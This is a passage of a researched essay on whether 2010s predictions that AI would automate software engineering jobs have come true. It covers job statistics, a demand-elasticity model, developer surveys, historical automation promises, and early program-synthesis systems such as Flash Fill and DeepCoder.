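# Programs that write programs: the 2010s fear that software engineers would be automated away, and how it has fared

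## What was predicted, and what would count as it coming true

Software engineers design, write and maintain computer programs. Computer scientists have long tried to automate part of that work through program synthesis, in which software produces a program from a specification, such as a set of example inputs and their expected outputs. As machine learning improved in the 2010s, some programmers, economists and commentators came to expect that such tools would take over engineers' work and eventually their jobs. Many others in the field thought their jobs would be among the last to be automated. The question became a practical one after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict text. Because program code is text, such a model can write code on request.

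### Four claims

The plainest version of the prediction came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Will humans even write code in 2040*, Billings, McCaskey and colleagues (2017) expected that "machines, instead of humans, will write most of their own code by 2040". They imagined a researcher asking a colleague how warm a cup of coffee will be after ten minutes. The colleague writes a program to find out, and they asked whether that colleague has to be human. They expected machines to work "under human direction" and drew no conclusion about how many programmers would have work. They were interested in how scientists would cope with increasingly varied hardware.

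Others did draw conclusions about jobs. Slashdot's *The Working Dead*, a digest of a 2017 magazine article on dying computer jobs, quoted a regional dean of Northeastern University who doubted that the world would need as many coders after 2020. The dean thought 90 percent of coding was translating business specifications. Mcafee (2017), in *Soon, The Only Tech Jobs Will Be Design Or Data*, wrote that coding schools would soon be obsolete, and passed on a friend's forecast that application development would shrink to two jobs, user-experience design and data science. *Developers Say IT Jobs Will be First Professions to be Replaced* (2017), from the research firm Evans Data, reported a survey of more than 500 developers who were building AI. The jobs they were most likely to be trying to replace were in IT maintenance and administration, which is close to software engineering but distinct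 from it.

A year earlier the same firm had asked developers to name the most worrisome thing in their careers. The largest group, 29.1%, chose "I and my development efforts are replaced by artificial intelligence", according to ADTmag's *Developers' No. 1 Worry?* (2016). In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable". Both statements could mean several things. The prediction includes at least four separate claims, and each needs its own test.

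- Machines will write most code. This is a claim about coding, the writing and changing of program text, and the thing to measure is the share of new code that software produces. It could come true with every engineer still at work.
- Fewer people will make software for a living. Here the measure is a head count. A fall in the count would confirm the claim outright. Growth that continues, but more slowly than it otherwise would have, is a weaker result and depends on a guess about what would have happened without AI.
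- Newcomers will stop getting hired. The test is what happens to junior workers, meaning people in entry-level roles, or those aged 22 to 25 where a study sorts by age. Firms can keep all their experienced staff and take on no beginners, so the total may hardly move while this comes true.
- Programming will suffer earlier or harder than other work. No figure about programmers alone can settle this. If software lost a tenth of its jobs while accounting lost a fifth, the claim would be false. Nor is a high exposure score enough, since exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or is already doing, and does not forecast job loss.

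The deadlines differ as well. The dean's date has passed, while Oak Ridge's is still fourteen years off.

### What the job consists of

Much of the disagreement about the second claim is over how much of a software job is coding. *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a careers guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, states that writing code "is not their primary responsibility" when describing developers. According to the guide, developers start by asking how a customer plans to use the software. They then work out what else it requires, such as security, design each piece and plan how the pieces fit together. After release they maintain and upgrade the software, and they document all of it for whoever works on it next.

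Surveys of working time broadly agree, though the numbers depend heavily on what counts as coding. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) asked Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the past week. Meetings and communication took about 12% of the week, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. The rest went to testing, documentation, security, customer support and other tasks. The developers wanted to spend about 20% of the week coding. Only 484 of the 6,000 people invited gave complete answers, and a company-wide security drive at the time may have distorted how they spent the week.

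Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, reported in its survey *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* that developers spend 32% of their week writing or improving code, 19% on maintenance and 12% on testing. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which gathers several such studies, reports that the share of time spent coding ranges from 11–16% in surveys that divide work into many activities to more than 60% when coding includes related work such as debugging and restructuring old code. It also cites a study of 3,148 hours of work by 78 professionals, which found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs.

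Even if coding is only a ninth of the job, a tool that writes code well may be able to do more than a ninth of it. The Microsoft survey lists debugging, writing tests, restructuring, documentation and code review separately, but these also consist largely of reading and writing text about programs, so the tool may do a good part of them too. The activities furthest from its reach are those that depend on other people, above all finding out what a customer wants.

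US statistics also split the trade into two occupations, and many readers have misread the employment figures by confusing the two. Software developers design and build software. Computer programmers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, turn the designs of developers and engineers into instructions a computer can follow, then test and correct them. Their job is much closer to pure coding. The bureau counted about 1.7 million developer jobs in 2025 and 121,200 programmer jobs in 2024. It expects developer jobs to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, and programmer jobs to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034.

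The line between programmers and developers is blurry. The bureau notes that their duties overlap in some businesses, and it expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move to developers. A fall in the number of programmers may therefore partly reflect a change of job title. The Labor Department's database of occupations lists tasks for developers that make them look as if they hardly code. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, thought this was wrong, pointed to developers' own descriptions of their duties, and counted them as coders anyway. In the household survey they used, developers made up 1.37% of US employment in 2022 and programmers 0.29%, a ratio of about five to one, while the bureau's job counts give fourteen to one. The bureau probably counts as developers some people who call themselves programmers in the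 survey.

It therefore makes sense to count both occupations together when judging the second claim. A collapse in employment among programmers alone would be serious for them, but they are a small part of the people who make software.

### From faster coding to more or fewer jobs

Suppose that coding takes 30% of an engineer's time, close to Sonar's figure, and that a tool makes it three times as fast. The other 70% of the work takes as long as before, and the coding now takes 10% instead of 30%. A project that took 1 unit of time takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, so each person turns out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much software. In general, if coding is a share s of the job and becomes k times as fast, output per person rises by the factor

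A = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Even a tool that coded instantly would raise output per person to only about 1.43 times its old level (1/0.7), because meetings, design and testing would still take 70% of the original time.

Whether this means fewer engineers depends on how much more software people buy once it gets cheaper. Economists express that as the demand elasticity, e: the percentage by which the amount bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Let wages stay fixed and let the price of software follow the cost of the labour in it. If each person makes A times as much, the labour cost of a given piece of software falls to 1/A of what it was, and so does its price. Customers then buy A^e times as much. Since each engineer now makes A times as much, the number of engineers changes by the factor

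A^e / A = A^(e−1).

If A = 2, output per person doubles and the price halves. With e = 0.5, customers then buy 1.41 times as much software. Because each engineer produces twice as much, this takes only 0.71 times the old workforce, and 29% of the jobs disappear. With e = 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much, and employment rises to 1.41 times its old level. The dividing line is e = 1, where demand grows exactly as much as productivity and employment doesn't change.

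Here is the same arithmetic for coding that becomes three times as fast, with three different shares of coding in the job:

| Coding's share of the job | Output per person | Employment if e = 0.5 | Employment if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 0.77 | 1.29 |

The share of coding determines the size of the effect and the elasticity determines its direction, so two people can agree about how good the tools are and still disagree about whether jobs will grow or shrink. Crane and Soto wrote that nobody can tell in advance which case applies to coding, though they thought growth more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which most workplace experiments, across many kinds of work, found productivity gains of 15–30%. That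 would put A between 1.15 and 1.3, although the experiments used older tools.

The formula assumes that prices fall in step with productivity gains, which may not hold. If wages make up only half the price of software, and servers, sales and profit make up the rest, doubling output per person lowers the price to 0.75 of its old level instead of 0.5. At e = 1.5, customers then buy 1.54 times as much, and employment falls to 0.77 of its old level instead of rising to 1.41, as the simple formula predicts. Elastic demand therefore doesn't protect jobs by itself, because the savings also have to reach customers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes the related point that machines only slightly better than people can take jobs without making anything much cheaper. The formula also assumes fixed wages, but if demand grows quickly and engineers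 are scarce, firms will bid up their pay, and part of the gain will go to higher salaries instead of more jobs.

The most important assumption is that making software still takes people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that cheaper work expands an occupation only if demand responds strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the human part of the job. The AI Frontiers essay illustrates the second condition with corn. Harvesting machines brought the farm price down to about 10 cents a pound, yet a pound of corn chips costs around $4 because transport, processing and shelf-stacking still need a lot of labour. Money goes to the steps that machines do badly, which in software might be finding out what people want and taking responsibility for the result.

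If no such step remains, the formula no longer applies. When e is above 1, it gives a number of engineers that grows without limit as A rises, which makes sense only while each piece of software takes some human time. Once it takes none, output per person is undefined, and employment is zero whatever the elasticity and however much software the world buys.

### Slower hiring, layoffs and a shrinking occupation

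Even a clear fall in demand for engineers can show up in hiring figures rather than layoffs. If a firm with 100 engineers loses ten in a year to other jobs or retirement and hires only four replacements, it ends the year with 94 without dismissing anyone. The people who would have filled the other six jobs, many of them at the start of their careers, lose out but don't appear in any count of layoffs.

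Layoffs are easier to see than a fall in total employment, but they don't necessarily cause one, since a laid-off engineer may soon find work at another firm. Employers can also keep hiring in an occupation that shrinks for years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 7,200 fewer computer programmer jobs in 2034 than in 2024, but also about 5,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

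*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) separates these channels in a computer simulation of a labour market where AI workers compete with people for jobs. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points and 21.6 fewer people had work, 13.0 because of reduced hiring and 8.6 because of layoffs. Firms laid off 22 people in a typical run, but most of them found new jobs. At an elasticity of 2, layoffs instead accounted for more of the job loss than reduced hiring. At 4 and 8, unemployment rose by less than one percentage point.

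An elasticity of 1.5 would have created jobs under the simple formula. In this model it destroyed them, because AI could fill a post outright and firms that could not grow used it to replace existing staff. These results come from a model rather than a real labour market, but they show that the first two claims are only loosely connected, because AI ended up doing about a third of the work whether elasticity was high or low.

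## Who worried in the 2010s, and why most programmers did not

### What the surveys asked

In March 2016 several news sites reported the Evans Data finding that 29.1% of developers named replacement by AI as their chief career worry. *1 in 3 Developers Fear AI Will Replace Them*, posted by dcblogs on Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, rounded the figure up to a third. The figure is weaker evidence of fear than the headlines suggested.

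About 550 developers had answered. The question did not cover how likely replacement was or when it might come, so a developer could pick AI while thinking replacement unlikely. Someone who picked another worry may have ranked AI second. The wording of the answer, "I and my development efforts", also suited developers who expected to stay employed but feared that an AI product would displace the app they had built. The list also split worry about platforms into two answers. Twenty-three percent feared that the platform they built for, such as a phone's operating system, would become obsolete, and 14% feared that a new one would not catch on. Together, these platform worries made up 37% of answers, more than AI did.

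Evans had never asked about AI before, according to TechCentral.ie's *Third of software developers fear AI will replace them* (2016), so the survey cannot show whether the fear was growing. The firm's research director, Michael Rasalan, likened the fear to the older worry that technology will outpace one's skills. ADTmag reported that more than three-quarters of respondents expected AI in general to be a great benefit to mankind and a little over 60% thought it could be a disaster, so at least a third believed both.

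Developers who had worked with machine learning had reason to be calm about it. In *Developers Worried That AI May Take Their Jobs*, Taft (2016) cited an Evans survey, from the previous October, of developers working with large data sets. Among those who knew machine learning, 44% said that applications using it needed their direct intervention most or all of the time, 47% said some of the time, and only 2.6% said that the applications needed no human input.

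In Evans Data's 2017 survey of developers building AI, 51% said their projects aimed to replace IT activities and 41% said customer support, though respondents could name more than one target. Nearly as many, 47%, were trying to supplement IT work. These answers describe intentions, mostly for maintenance and administration, so they give little idea of what would happen to people who write programs.

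The 71% in Evans Data's *Seventy-One Percent of Developers Fear They Will be Replaced by Generative AI* (2023) is not directly comparable with the 29% of 2016. The 2023 survey covered AI and machine-learning developers, and it counted those who believed AI would replace them, rather than those who put that worry first. In the same survey, 26% thought AI was already putting developers out of work, and another 40% expected it to start within a year. Evans Data also reported that 34% felt safe because their work needs creativity. Since 71% and 34% add up to more than 100%, either some people gave both answers or the two percentages were calculated from different groups of respondents.

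None of these surveys measured how many developers in the 2010s expected to lose their jobs. The claim that most did not is an inference from the 71% who put some other worry first in 2016 and from what programmers wrote at the time.

### The case for worry

The writers who expected programming work to disappear were impressed by how much of each new program already consisted of parts that someone else had made. They seldom imagined a machine that would program as a person does.

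*Programming without Programmers?*, an August 2016 post from the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, put the argument most carefully. The writer, who had been around software for 35 years, thought engineers' productivity was soaring. Engineers could download open-source libraries, free collections of ready-made code, and rent the rest through APIs, the interfaces by which one program uses another company's service. They no longer had to build payments or image recognition themselves, and much of the remaining work was writing "glue code" to join the parts. The firm had a stake in this story because it had invested in the companies behind all the services the post named.

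Someone still has to write the glue code, but the post argued that this work would shrink too. Its author had just written a short script to replace the links in a document with the titles of the pages they led to. He or she imagined a user instead talking a computer through the task once, telling it to find the next link, open the page and copy the headline. The computer would ask whether it had picked out the right headline, then repeat the task on the remaining links. The author conceded that a recorder that worked for any task would remain extremely difficult to build for a long time, but thought that most people need one only for a limited domain such as documents.

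Two people had objected on Twitter. One said they had been hearing about programming without programmers for about 25 years. The other said any program that could write interesting code on command would be "basically a General AI". The post rejected both objections, though it predicted that a solution would not come soon. It said programming would get easier for the vast majority of tasks, but did not say there would be fewer programmers.

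Mcafee, an engineer, predicted that there would be no market left for custom web developers. Mcafee argued that web programming had largely become configuration, and that an engineer would soon be able to assemble an application in minutes by dragging components together in a browser. Programmers had already moved from assembly language, which closely follows the machine's own instructions, to general-purpose languages, and from hand-built servers to cloud computing, and each step had automated the lower-level work beneath it. Sceptics cited the same history as evidence against the prediction.

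In *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy (2017), an AI researcher at Tesla, made the more radical argument that for many problems nobody would need to write the program at all. Instead of spelling out each instruction, the programmer would collect examples of the right behaviour, such as labelled photographs, and choose a rough structure for a neural network. Training then adjusts the network's weights, millions of numbers that take the place of code, until the network reproduces the examples. Image recognition, speech and translation already used this approach, and researchers had replaced a core part of a database with a trained network that ran up to 70% faster.

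Karpathy limited the claim to problems where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to program, and where a computer can easily test the result many times. He acknowledged that engineers would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. He expected teams to split into people who tend the data and "a few 1.0 programmers" who maintain the surrounding code. An earlier wording, preserved in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017), predicted that many future programmers would label and clean data instead of maintaining complex software. Karpathy was therefore forecasting different work for programmers, probably duller, rather than no work.

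Karpathy's prediction came true in the fields he listed and hardly anywhere else. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, observed that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still ran on conventional code. Neural networks learned to write that code rather than replace it. Trencseni also summarises Karpathy's later idea of "Software 3.0", in which people program large language models in English.

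### What programmers answered

The March 2016 Slashdot thread drew more than 300 comments. People chose whether to comment, and readers voted comments up or down, so the thread is a guide to which arguments programmers liked, but not to how many held them. A good part of the thread was jokes. Several people thought outsourcing, visa workers or colleagues in their twenties were a much more immediate danger than AI, and one compared fear of AI to "fearing meteors more than climate change".

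According to one highly rated comment, well-paid developers earn their money by taking vague specifications and working out what the business really needs, and "if you do write perfect specs, you've essentially written the program." A complete specification has to cover every case, including what happens when a customer orders zero items or the bank's computer fails to answer halfway through a payment. Deciding all this is the difficult part, and turning the decisions into code is routine. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks had made the same point thirty years earlier in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), where he wrote that nothing in building software is as hard as "deciding precisely what to build" and that clients usually do not know what they want.

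A reply in the thread objected that if software handled the step from specification to code, the people who need the program could work out their own requirements without a programmer, as they already had for anything that fits in a spreadsheet. Ali's *Will programming be automated?* presents a similar argument that a group of coding-school graduates had in February 2017. One of them suggested that non-programmers might do better than developers if they could write an English sentence and quickly see the app change, because they know what the product is for. Another doubted that anything would be gained, since teaching people to write rigidly structured English is much like teaching them a programming language. Ali added that an employer could still save money by firing programmers and hiring cheaper "specs writers". A continuing need for specifications therefore wouldn't guarantee that current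 programmers kept their jobs or their pay.

Brooks's evidence also supports the other side. He believed that clients cannot specify a modern program correctly until they have tried some versions of it. When each version took months to build, that was a good reason to keep engineers close by. If a version takes minutes, the client can try twenty alone. Customers will also accept a less exact fit when a custom program is too expensive. According to Brooks, the buyer of a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but buyers of $50,000 office machines in the 1980s could not, so they changed their payroll procedures to suit off-the-shelf packages.

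Other programmers felt safe because their job was difficult. One wrote that AI would be able to hold conversations, walk, drive and take the children to school before it could write a typical complex program, and that by then it could also program a better version of itself. This is the same objection as the "General AI" one from Twitter. The ranking seems to be based on how hard each task feels to a person. Somebody in Ali's chat guessed the opposite, that driving a car was a lot harder for a computer than writing code. AI did learn to hold conversations before it learned to program, but only just, because the same language models turned out to do both. Trencseni estimated that by 2025 coding assistants were involved in nearly every change that programmers made.

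Another commenter pointed out a second fault in the argument from difficulty, which is that AI can put people out of work without doing their whole job. This commenter thought that tools that automated two-thirds of a developer's work would lead to mass layoffs. That is right if customers keep wanting the same amount of software, since each developer could do the work of three.

The professionals who commented mostly talked about the near future. In *Developers*, a December 2016 post, an analyst at the research firm Forrester called it "still science fiction" for a system to write code from a business requirement in ordinary language. The analyst expected AI to make developers more productive in the short term, with testing the most popular place to start. An analyst at another firm, IDC, told Taft that less creative jobs, such as news reporting, were more vulnerable.

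The sharpest rebuttal came from Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist who was building software to repair bugs automatically. The *New York Review of Books* had published an article by Sue Halpern that put the chance of machines taking over programming within two decades at about 50 percent. Halpern added that this was already happening, because programmers relied on code that "debugs and rewrites itself". Meyer replied in *The Robots Are Taking Over! (Perhaps Not Quite Yet)*, a 2015 post on the site of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that no such thing was in common use. Meyer's own system, AutoFix, was among the more advanced, but it worked only on programs in Eiffel, a little-used language, and only if programmers had written down what each part was supposed to guarantee. Colleagues in the field laughed when Meyer showed them the article. Meyer was plainly better informed than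 Halpern about the state of the art in 2015, but the post barely addresses the two-decade forecast, which still has nine years to run.

Some people who replied accepted that the tools would work but denied that jobs would disappear. A commenter on Slashdot wrote that it would be simplistic to think that if programmers became twice as productive, half of them must lose their jobs. A company won't hire programmers for a project that would cost $1 million to build but be worth only $750,000 to it. If programmers worked twice as fast, the project would cost $500,000, and the company would go ahead.

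Another commenter replied scornfully that "most software is already 'good enough'" and asked how many more word processors and web browsers anyone needs. This critic pointed out that a program with a hundred million users does not take 100,000 times as many programmers as one with a thousand. The first commenter retorted that this assumes people have already thought of every kind of software worth having, and that time would tell. Both were arguing about the elasticity of demand, discussed in the previous section, but neither had a figure for it. The earlier example shows that some new projects will become worthwhile, but not that there will be enough of them. Ten years later, Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, found developer employment at a record after three years of AI use. This favours the first commenter, although much besides the price of programming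 affects employment.

### Earlier promises

Someone in the thread asked whether anyone remembered The Last One, a program generator released in 1981. Older programmers had already heard predictions that software would replace them, and that memory probably calmed them more than any argument about specifications.

Promises to automate programming are nearly as old as the trade. In the early 1950s, people used "automatic programming" to mean almost anything that spared a programmer from writing raw machine instructions. These systems made the computer five or ten times slower. According to Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, some promoters credited them with almost human understanding, but a closer look revealed something clumsy and inefficient. John Backus led the IBM team that tried to do better with Fortran, a language in which scientists could write something close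 to ordinary algebra. In its preliminary report on the language, IBM (1954) promised that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which then took more than three-quarters of the time needed to solve a problem.

COBOL followed in 1959, with a syntax close to English so that non-programmers could read it and perhaps write it. Businesses adopted it widely, but Visser remarks in *a tiny history of software engineering* that people with English and business degrees still cannot write software.

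The Last One, which appeared in 1981, was named for the claim that it might be the last program a human ever had to write. Tebbutt (1981), in *The Last One*, described two outsiders in the west of England, one a bankrupt former heir and the other a tyre dealer, whose system asked its user questions in plain English. The user described the files, picked steps from menus, and answered further questions until no gaps remained. Five or six minutes later the system delivered a program of 100 to 200 lines in Basic. Tebbutt called these programs absolutely free of bugs, so any fault had to lie in the user's design. Sceptics said that design would always be the hard part. Tebbutt expected some coding jobs to go and a much larger market to more than make up for them, the same argument the Slashdot commenter would make 35 years later. The product had vanished by the end of the century. *The last one*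 (1999), a column in the journal *Work Study*, blamed hype rather than a conspiracy by rival suppliers.

In 1982 the computing author James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, a book about languages in which users state what they want rather than how to compute it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found its preface strikingly like today's fears. His post *Application development without programmers* (2025) quotes Martin as saying that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers per computer was falling so fast that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". Next came tools for computer-aided software engineering (CASE), which supported and partly automated the design and construction of programs. The consultancy Butler Cox (1990) told its clients that many of these tools were at an early stage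 and advised them to treat the claims with caution. Vendors kept promising software development without programmers. Haacked's *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (2009) made fun of an advertisement for a product that would supposedly let business analysts build applications ten times as fast with no programmers, and referred its makers to Brooks.

Brooks had tried to explain why the promises kept failing by dividing the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself, which has many interlocking parts, no two alike, that keep changing and have to fit other people's arbitrary rules. Accidental difficulties come from the means of expression, such as an awkward language or a slow machine. A new tool removes only accidental difficulties, so the most it can achieve depends on how much of the work they still take up. Even a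 tool that eliminated them would give a tenfold gain only if they took up more than nine-tenths of the work. The previous section's formula for output per person gives the same limit.

IBM's figure fits the scheme rather well. If coding and debugging took more than three-quarters of the time in 1954, eliminating them would have multiplied output by more than four. According to Brooks, most observers credited high-level languages with a factor of at least five. Later tools had less of this work to remove, and Brooks thought that by 1986 programmers spent most of their time on the concepts themselves.

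Brooks quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who had called automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Parnas argued that in most cases people still have to give the machine the method of solution, not just the problem, which is itself programming. Brooks allowed exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines, where a few numbers describe the problem and experts already know all the good methods.

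Programmers still find this persuasive. According to a passage Willison posted in December 2025, the hard part of programming, from punched cards to language models, has always been turning vague human thinking into something precise.

*No Silver Bullet* is a weaker defence of jobs, though, than its admirers suppose. Brooks ruled out only a tenfold gain from any single invention within ten years. A threefold gain is consistent with that claim, and it would eliminate 42% of the jobs if demand for software is inelastic (an elasticity of 0.5). His limit also applies only to tools that don't help with the essential work, so it doesn't cover a machine that could help to design a program or find out what the client wanted. The AI he examined consisted of speech recognition and of expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists.

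### What a run of false alarms is worth

Fortran, COBOL, The Last One, Martin's languages, CASE and the product of 2009 all came with promises to automate programming, and programmers were still needed after each one. How confident should that have made someone in 2016?

The crudest approach is to treat the six promises as repeated trials of the same thing, with no prior opinion about how often such promises come true. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for this situation, gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. After six failures, the next promise has a 12.5% chance of being real, and there is a 30% chance that at least one of the next three is. Those odds justify ignoring an advertisement, but they are little comfort to a student choosing a forty-year career.

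The six don't all test the same thing, however. The Last One, a program from 1981, disappeared because it couldn't do what its name promised, so its failure has no bearing on a tool that works. Fortran did work, and programmers prospered anyway, so it is the better precedent for anyone who expects AI to succeed. The same goes for SQL, a language for querying databases. In July 2026 Willison (2026) posted a passage recalling that companies once paid COBOL programmers to write the searches that a line or two of SQL now performs, and that the programmers' job "changed a little bit". These successes support the argument from demand, but only for tools that took over one layer of the work and left a person in charge of the next layer up.

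Some of the alarms were correct. IBM's 1954 cost breakdown listed "coding", the labour of putting a worked-out program into machine instructions, separately from "analysis and programming". Fortran eliminated most of that labour, and people then began to use "coding" to mean writing Fortran. By 1981 Tebbutt could joke about having heard of one person who was purely a program coder. Martin was also right, since nearly all computers now run without a programmer nearby, but the number of computers grew far faster than the number of programmers per computer fell. These stories are also biased, because only people whose trade survived its alarms are still around to tell them.

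Programmers had made the same appeal to history before and been wrong. By 1954, years of slow, oversold systems had persuaded them that "efficient programming was something that could not be automated", as Backus recalled, and he found it hard to convey to later readers how strong their scepticism had been. Their record of failures was at least as discouraging as the one Slashdot's readers could point to. Fortran came out in 1957 and showed that they were wrong about the technology, but it did not put them out of work.

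A programmer in 2016 therefore had fair reason to doubt that the next product would succeed, but weaker reason to doubt that any product ever would. Parnas's remark offers a better test than counting precedents because it can be applied to a particular tool. If the user must still supply the method of solution, the tool is another programming language, and the old pattern should hold. But if the user can state a problem loosely and get back a working program of useful size, the precedents no longer apply.

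## What program-writing software could do in the 2010s

By Parnas's test, several systems of the 2010s were already more than new programming languages. Their users supplied examples of correct results, or tests that a correct program would pass, and the software found a method. The results were very small, such as a formula for a spreadsheet column, five lines of list handling, or a patch of a few statements. These systems searched through possible programs, and the number of these grows so fast with length that the search soon becomes hopeless.

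### Filling a spreadsheet column from examples

Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel 2013, as the first mass-market product of this kind. The user types the result they want beside a row or two, and Excel writes a small program that fills in the rest. The method came from *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011), which began with a study of Excel help forums. Gulwani wanted software to replace the forum experts who wrote formulas for office workers who couldn't program. A worker would post a few rows of data with the results they wanted, an expert would reply with a formula, the worker would find a row where it failed, and the exchange could go on for days.

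In one forum case the user has a list of groceries and wants only the quantities. Suppose the user fills in two rows:

| Cell | Wanted result |
|---|---|
| CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ | 3.6 OZ |
| BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z | 15Z |

Programs in Gulwani's small language copy pieces of a cell, add fixed text and join the parts. They can also repeat a step, or treat cells in different formats differently. Many programs fit the first row alone, such as "print 3.6 OZ", "copy the last two words" and "copy the last six characters". The second row rules out all of those, but others survive:

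- Copy everything from the first digit to the end of the cell.
- Copy everything after the fourth space.
- Copy the first run of digits, copy whatever follows it, and join the two.

The software ranks the surviving programs by simplicity. Programs with fewer pieces rank higher, which counts against joining two copies, and so do programs whose patterns use larger classes of character. There are ten digits and only a few kinds of blank, so the second rule, read literally, favours "from the first digit" over "after the fourth space". The choice matters further down the list for "CHORE BOY HD SC SPNG 1 PK", where starting at the first digit gives the correct "1 PK" and starting after the fourth space gives "SPNG 1 PK". Gulwani's prototype highlighted any cell on which the surviving programs disagreed, so the user could check it.

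The number of remaining programs can be enormous. To get 706 out of the phone number 425-706-7709, for example, a program could copy the second number, the text between the first and last hyphens, or the first number with a hyphen on each side. The software avoids listing every program by storing the possible starting points of the copied text separately from the possible end points, so 20 descriptions of each represent 400 programs with only 40 entries. On more than 100 test problems, it took less than a tenth of a second on average and never needed more than four rounds of correction.

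Gulwani found no task that the language could express but the software failed to learn. But the language couldn't express tasks such as turning a date into a day of the week or adding up numbers, because the software handled a cell as a string of characters and had no information about what they meant. The software could also get a right answer by coincidence. A colleague wanted to count visits to the web pages in a folder called "pictures", and the prototype filled the column correctly, but it did so by checking whether the address contained six slashes, which was true of those pages and no others on the list. It would have counted a page stored one folder higher up as zero.

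Programmers got some use out of the prototype too. Another colleague, Rishabh Singh, needed lines of code linking more than 200 international dialling codes to their countries. Singh expected to spend about an hour typing them but finished in under a minute. But Flash Fill mostly did work that nobody would have hired a programmer to do.

### DeepCoder's guided search

Flash Fill is fast because it can work out each piece of the output separately. Most programs can't be divided so neatly, so a computer has to try one candidate after another. With 30 operations to choose from, there are 900 possible sequences of two steps, about 24 million of five steps, and about 590 trillion of ten steps, even before choosing which data each step works on.

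DeepCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, used a neural network to decide which candidate programs to try first. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) designed its programming language, which had 34 building blocks for handling whole numbers and lists of them, such as "sort", "sum" and "multiply by four". Each step in a program used the input or an earlier result. The user provided five pairs of inputs and outputs.

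In one example, the input is the list −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The outputs are all negative, divisible by four, and in descending order. A person might correctly guess that the program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the order. The network learned to use similar clues to estimate the probability that the program contained each of the 34 building blocks. In the most successful version, the search first used only the most likely blocks, then added the next most likely each time it failed. A bad guess therefore slowed the search down without ruling out the correct program.

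The hardest tests used programs of five steps, for which there were about ten billion possibilities. The most striking figure in *DeepCoder* is a 907-fold speed-up, from 8,181 seconds to 9, in the time needed to solve a fifth of the test problems. It flatters the network, because the search method in question was very slow without help. A plainer search that used no network solved the same share in 163 seconds. Comparing the fastest search of each sort gives a more modest result:

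| Share of problems solved | Fastest without the network | Fastest with it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 163 s | 9 s | 18 times |
| 40% | 2,887 s | 264 s | 11 times |
| 60% | 6,832 s | 2,654 s | 2.6 times |

The network helped least on the hardest searches, and its speed-up was too small to keep up with the growth in possible programs. Going from three steps to five had multiplied their number by about 5,000, or roughly 70 for each step, so even an 18-fold speed-up would not offset one more step. At the same rate of growth, there would be 50 trillion programs of seven steps. The plain search checked about three million programs a second and would have needed more than six months to check them all.

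Balog and colleagues also tried having a network write the whole program piece by piece, as language models now do. The network did about as well as the other methods only on programs of one or two steps.

DeepCoder could solve some of the simplest problems on programming-competition websites. In one, the task is to find the least money needed to buy each of k friends a painting, given a list of prices. The solution is to sort the prices, take the first k and add them up. DeepCoder could not solve harder competition problems, partly because the language it wrote programs in had no general way to write a loop.

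Much of DeepCoder's fame came from a mistaken report. In February 2017 *New Scientist* reported that it pieced together lines of code from existing software, and other outlets repeated this with embellishments, under headlines such as *AI learns to write its own code by stealing from other programs* (2017). SiliconANGLE's *New AI shows even programmers are not safe from automation* (2017) described the method as "simply cutting and pasting code". On Slashdot, jmcbain's *Microsoft Research Developing An AI To Put Coders Out of a Job* (2017) quoted a report that DeepCoder searched "a massive database of code snippets", and many of the replies ridiculed it for working that way. TNW (2017) compared the method to copying answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Even *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, repeated the database story in *Software Synthesis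 Learns By Example*.

There was no such database. To make training material, the researchers had a computer list programs in DeepCoder's own language, discard the redundant ones and run the rest to produce examples. Nextgov's *Microsoft’s AI is Learning to Write Code by Itself, Not Steal It* (2017) corrected the story the following month. In it, Marc Brockschmidt, one of DeepCoder's creators, said the system looked through "all possible programs you could write with this language" up to a certain length. He said the team had in mind people who "can't or don't want to code", which makes DeepCoder a more ambitious tool of the same kind as Flash Fill rather than a substitute for a software engineer.

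### Repairing programs by trial and error

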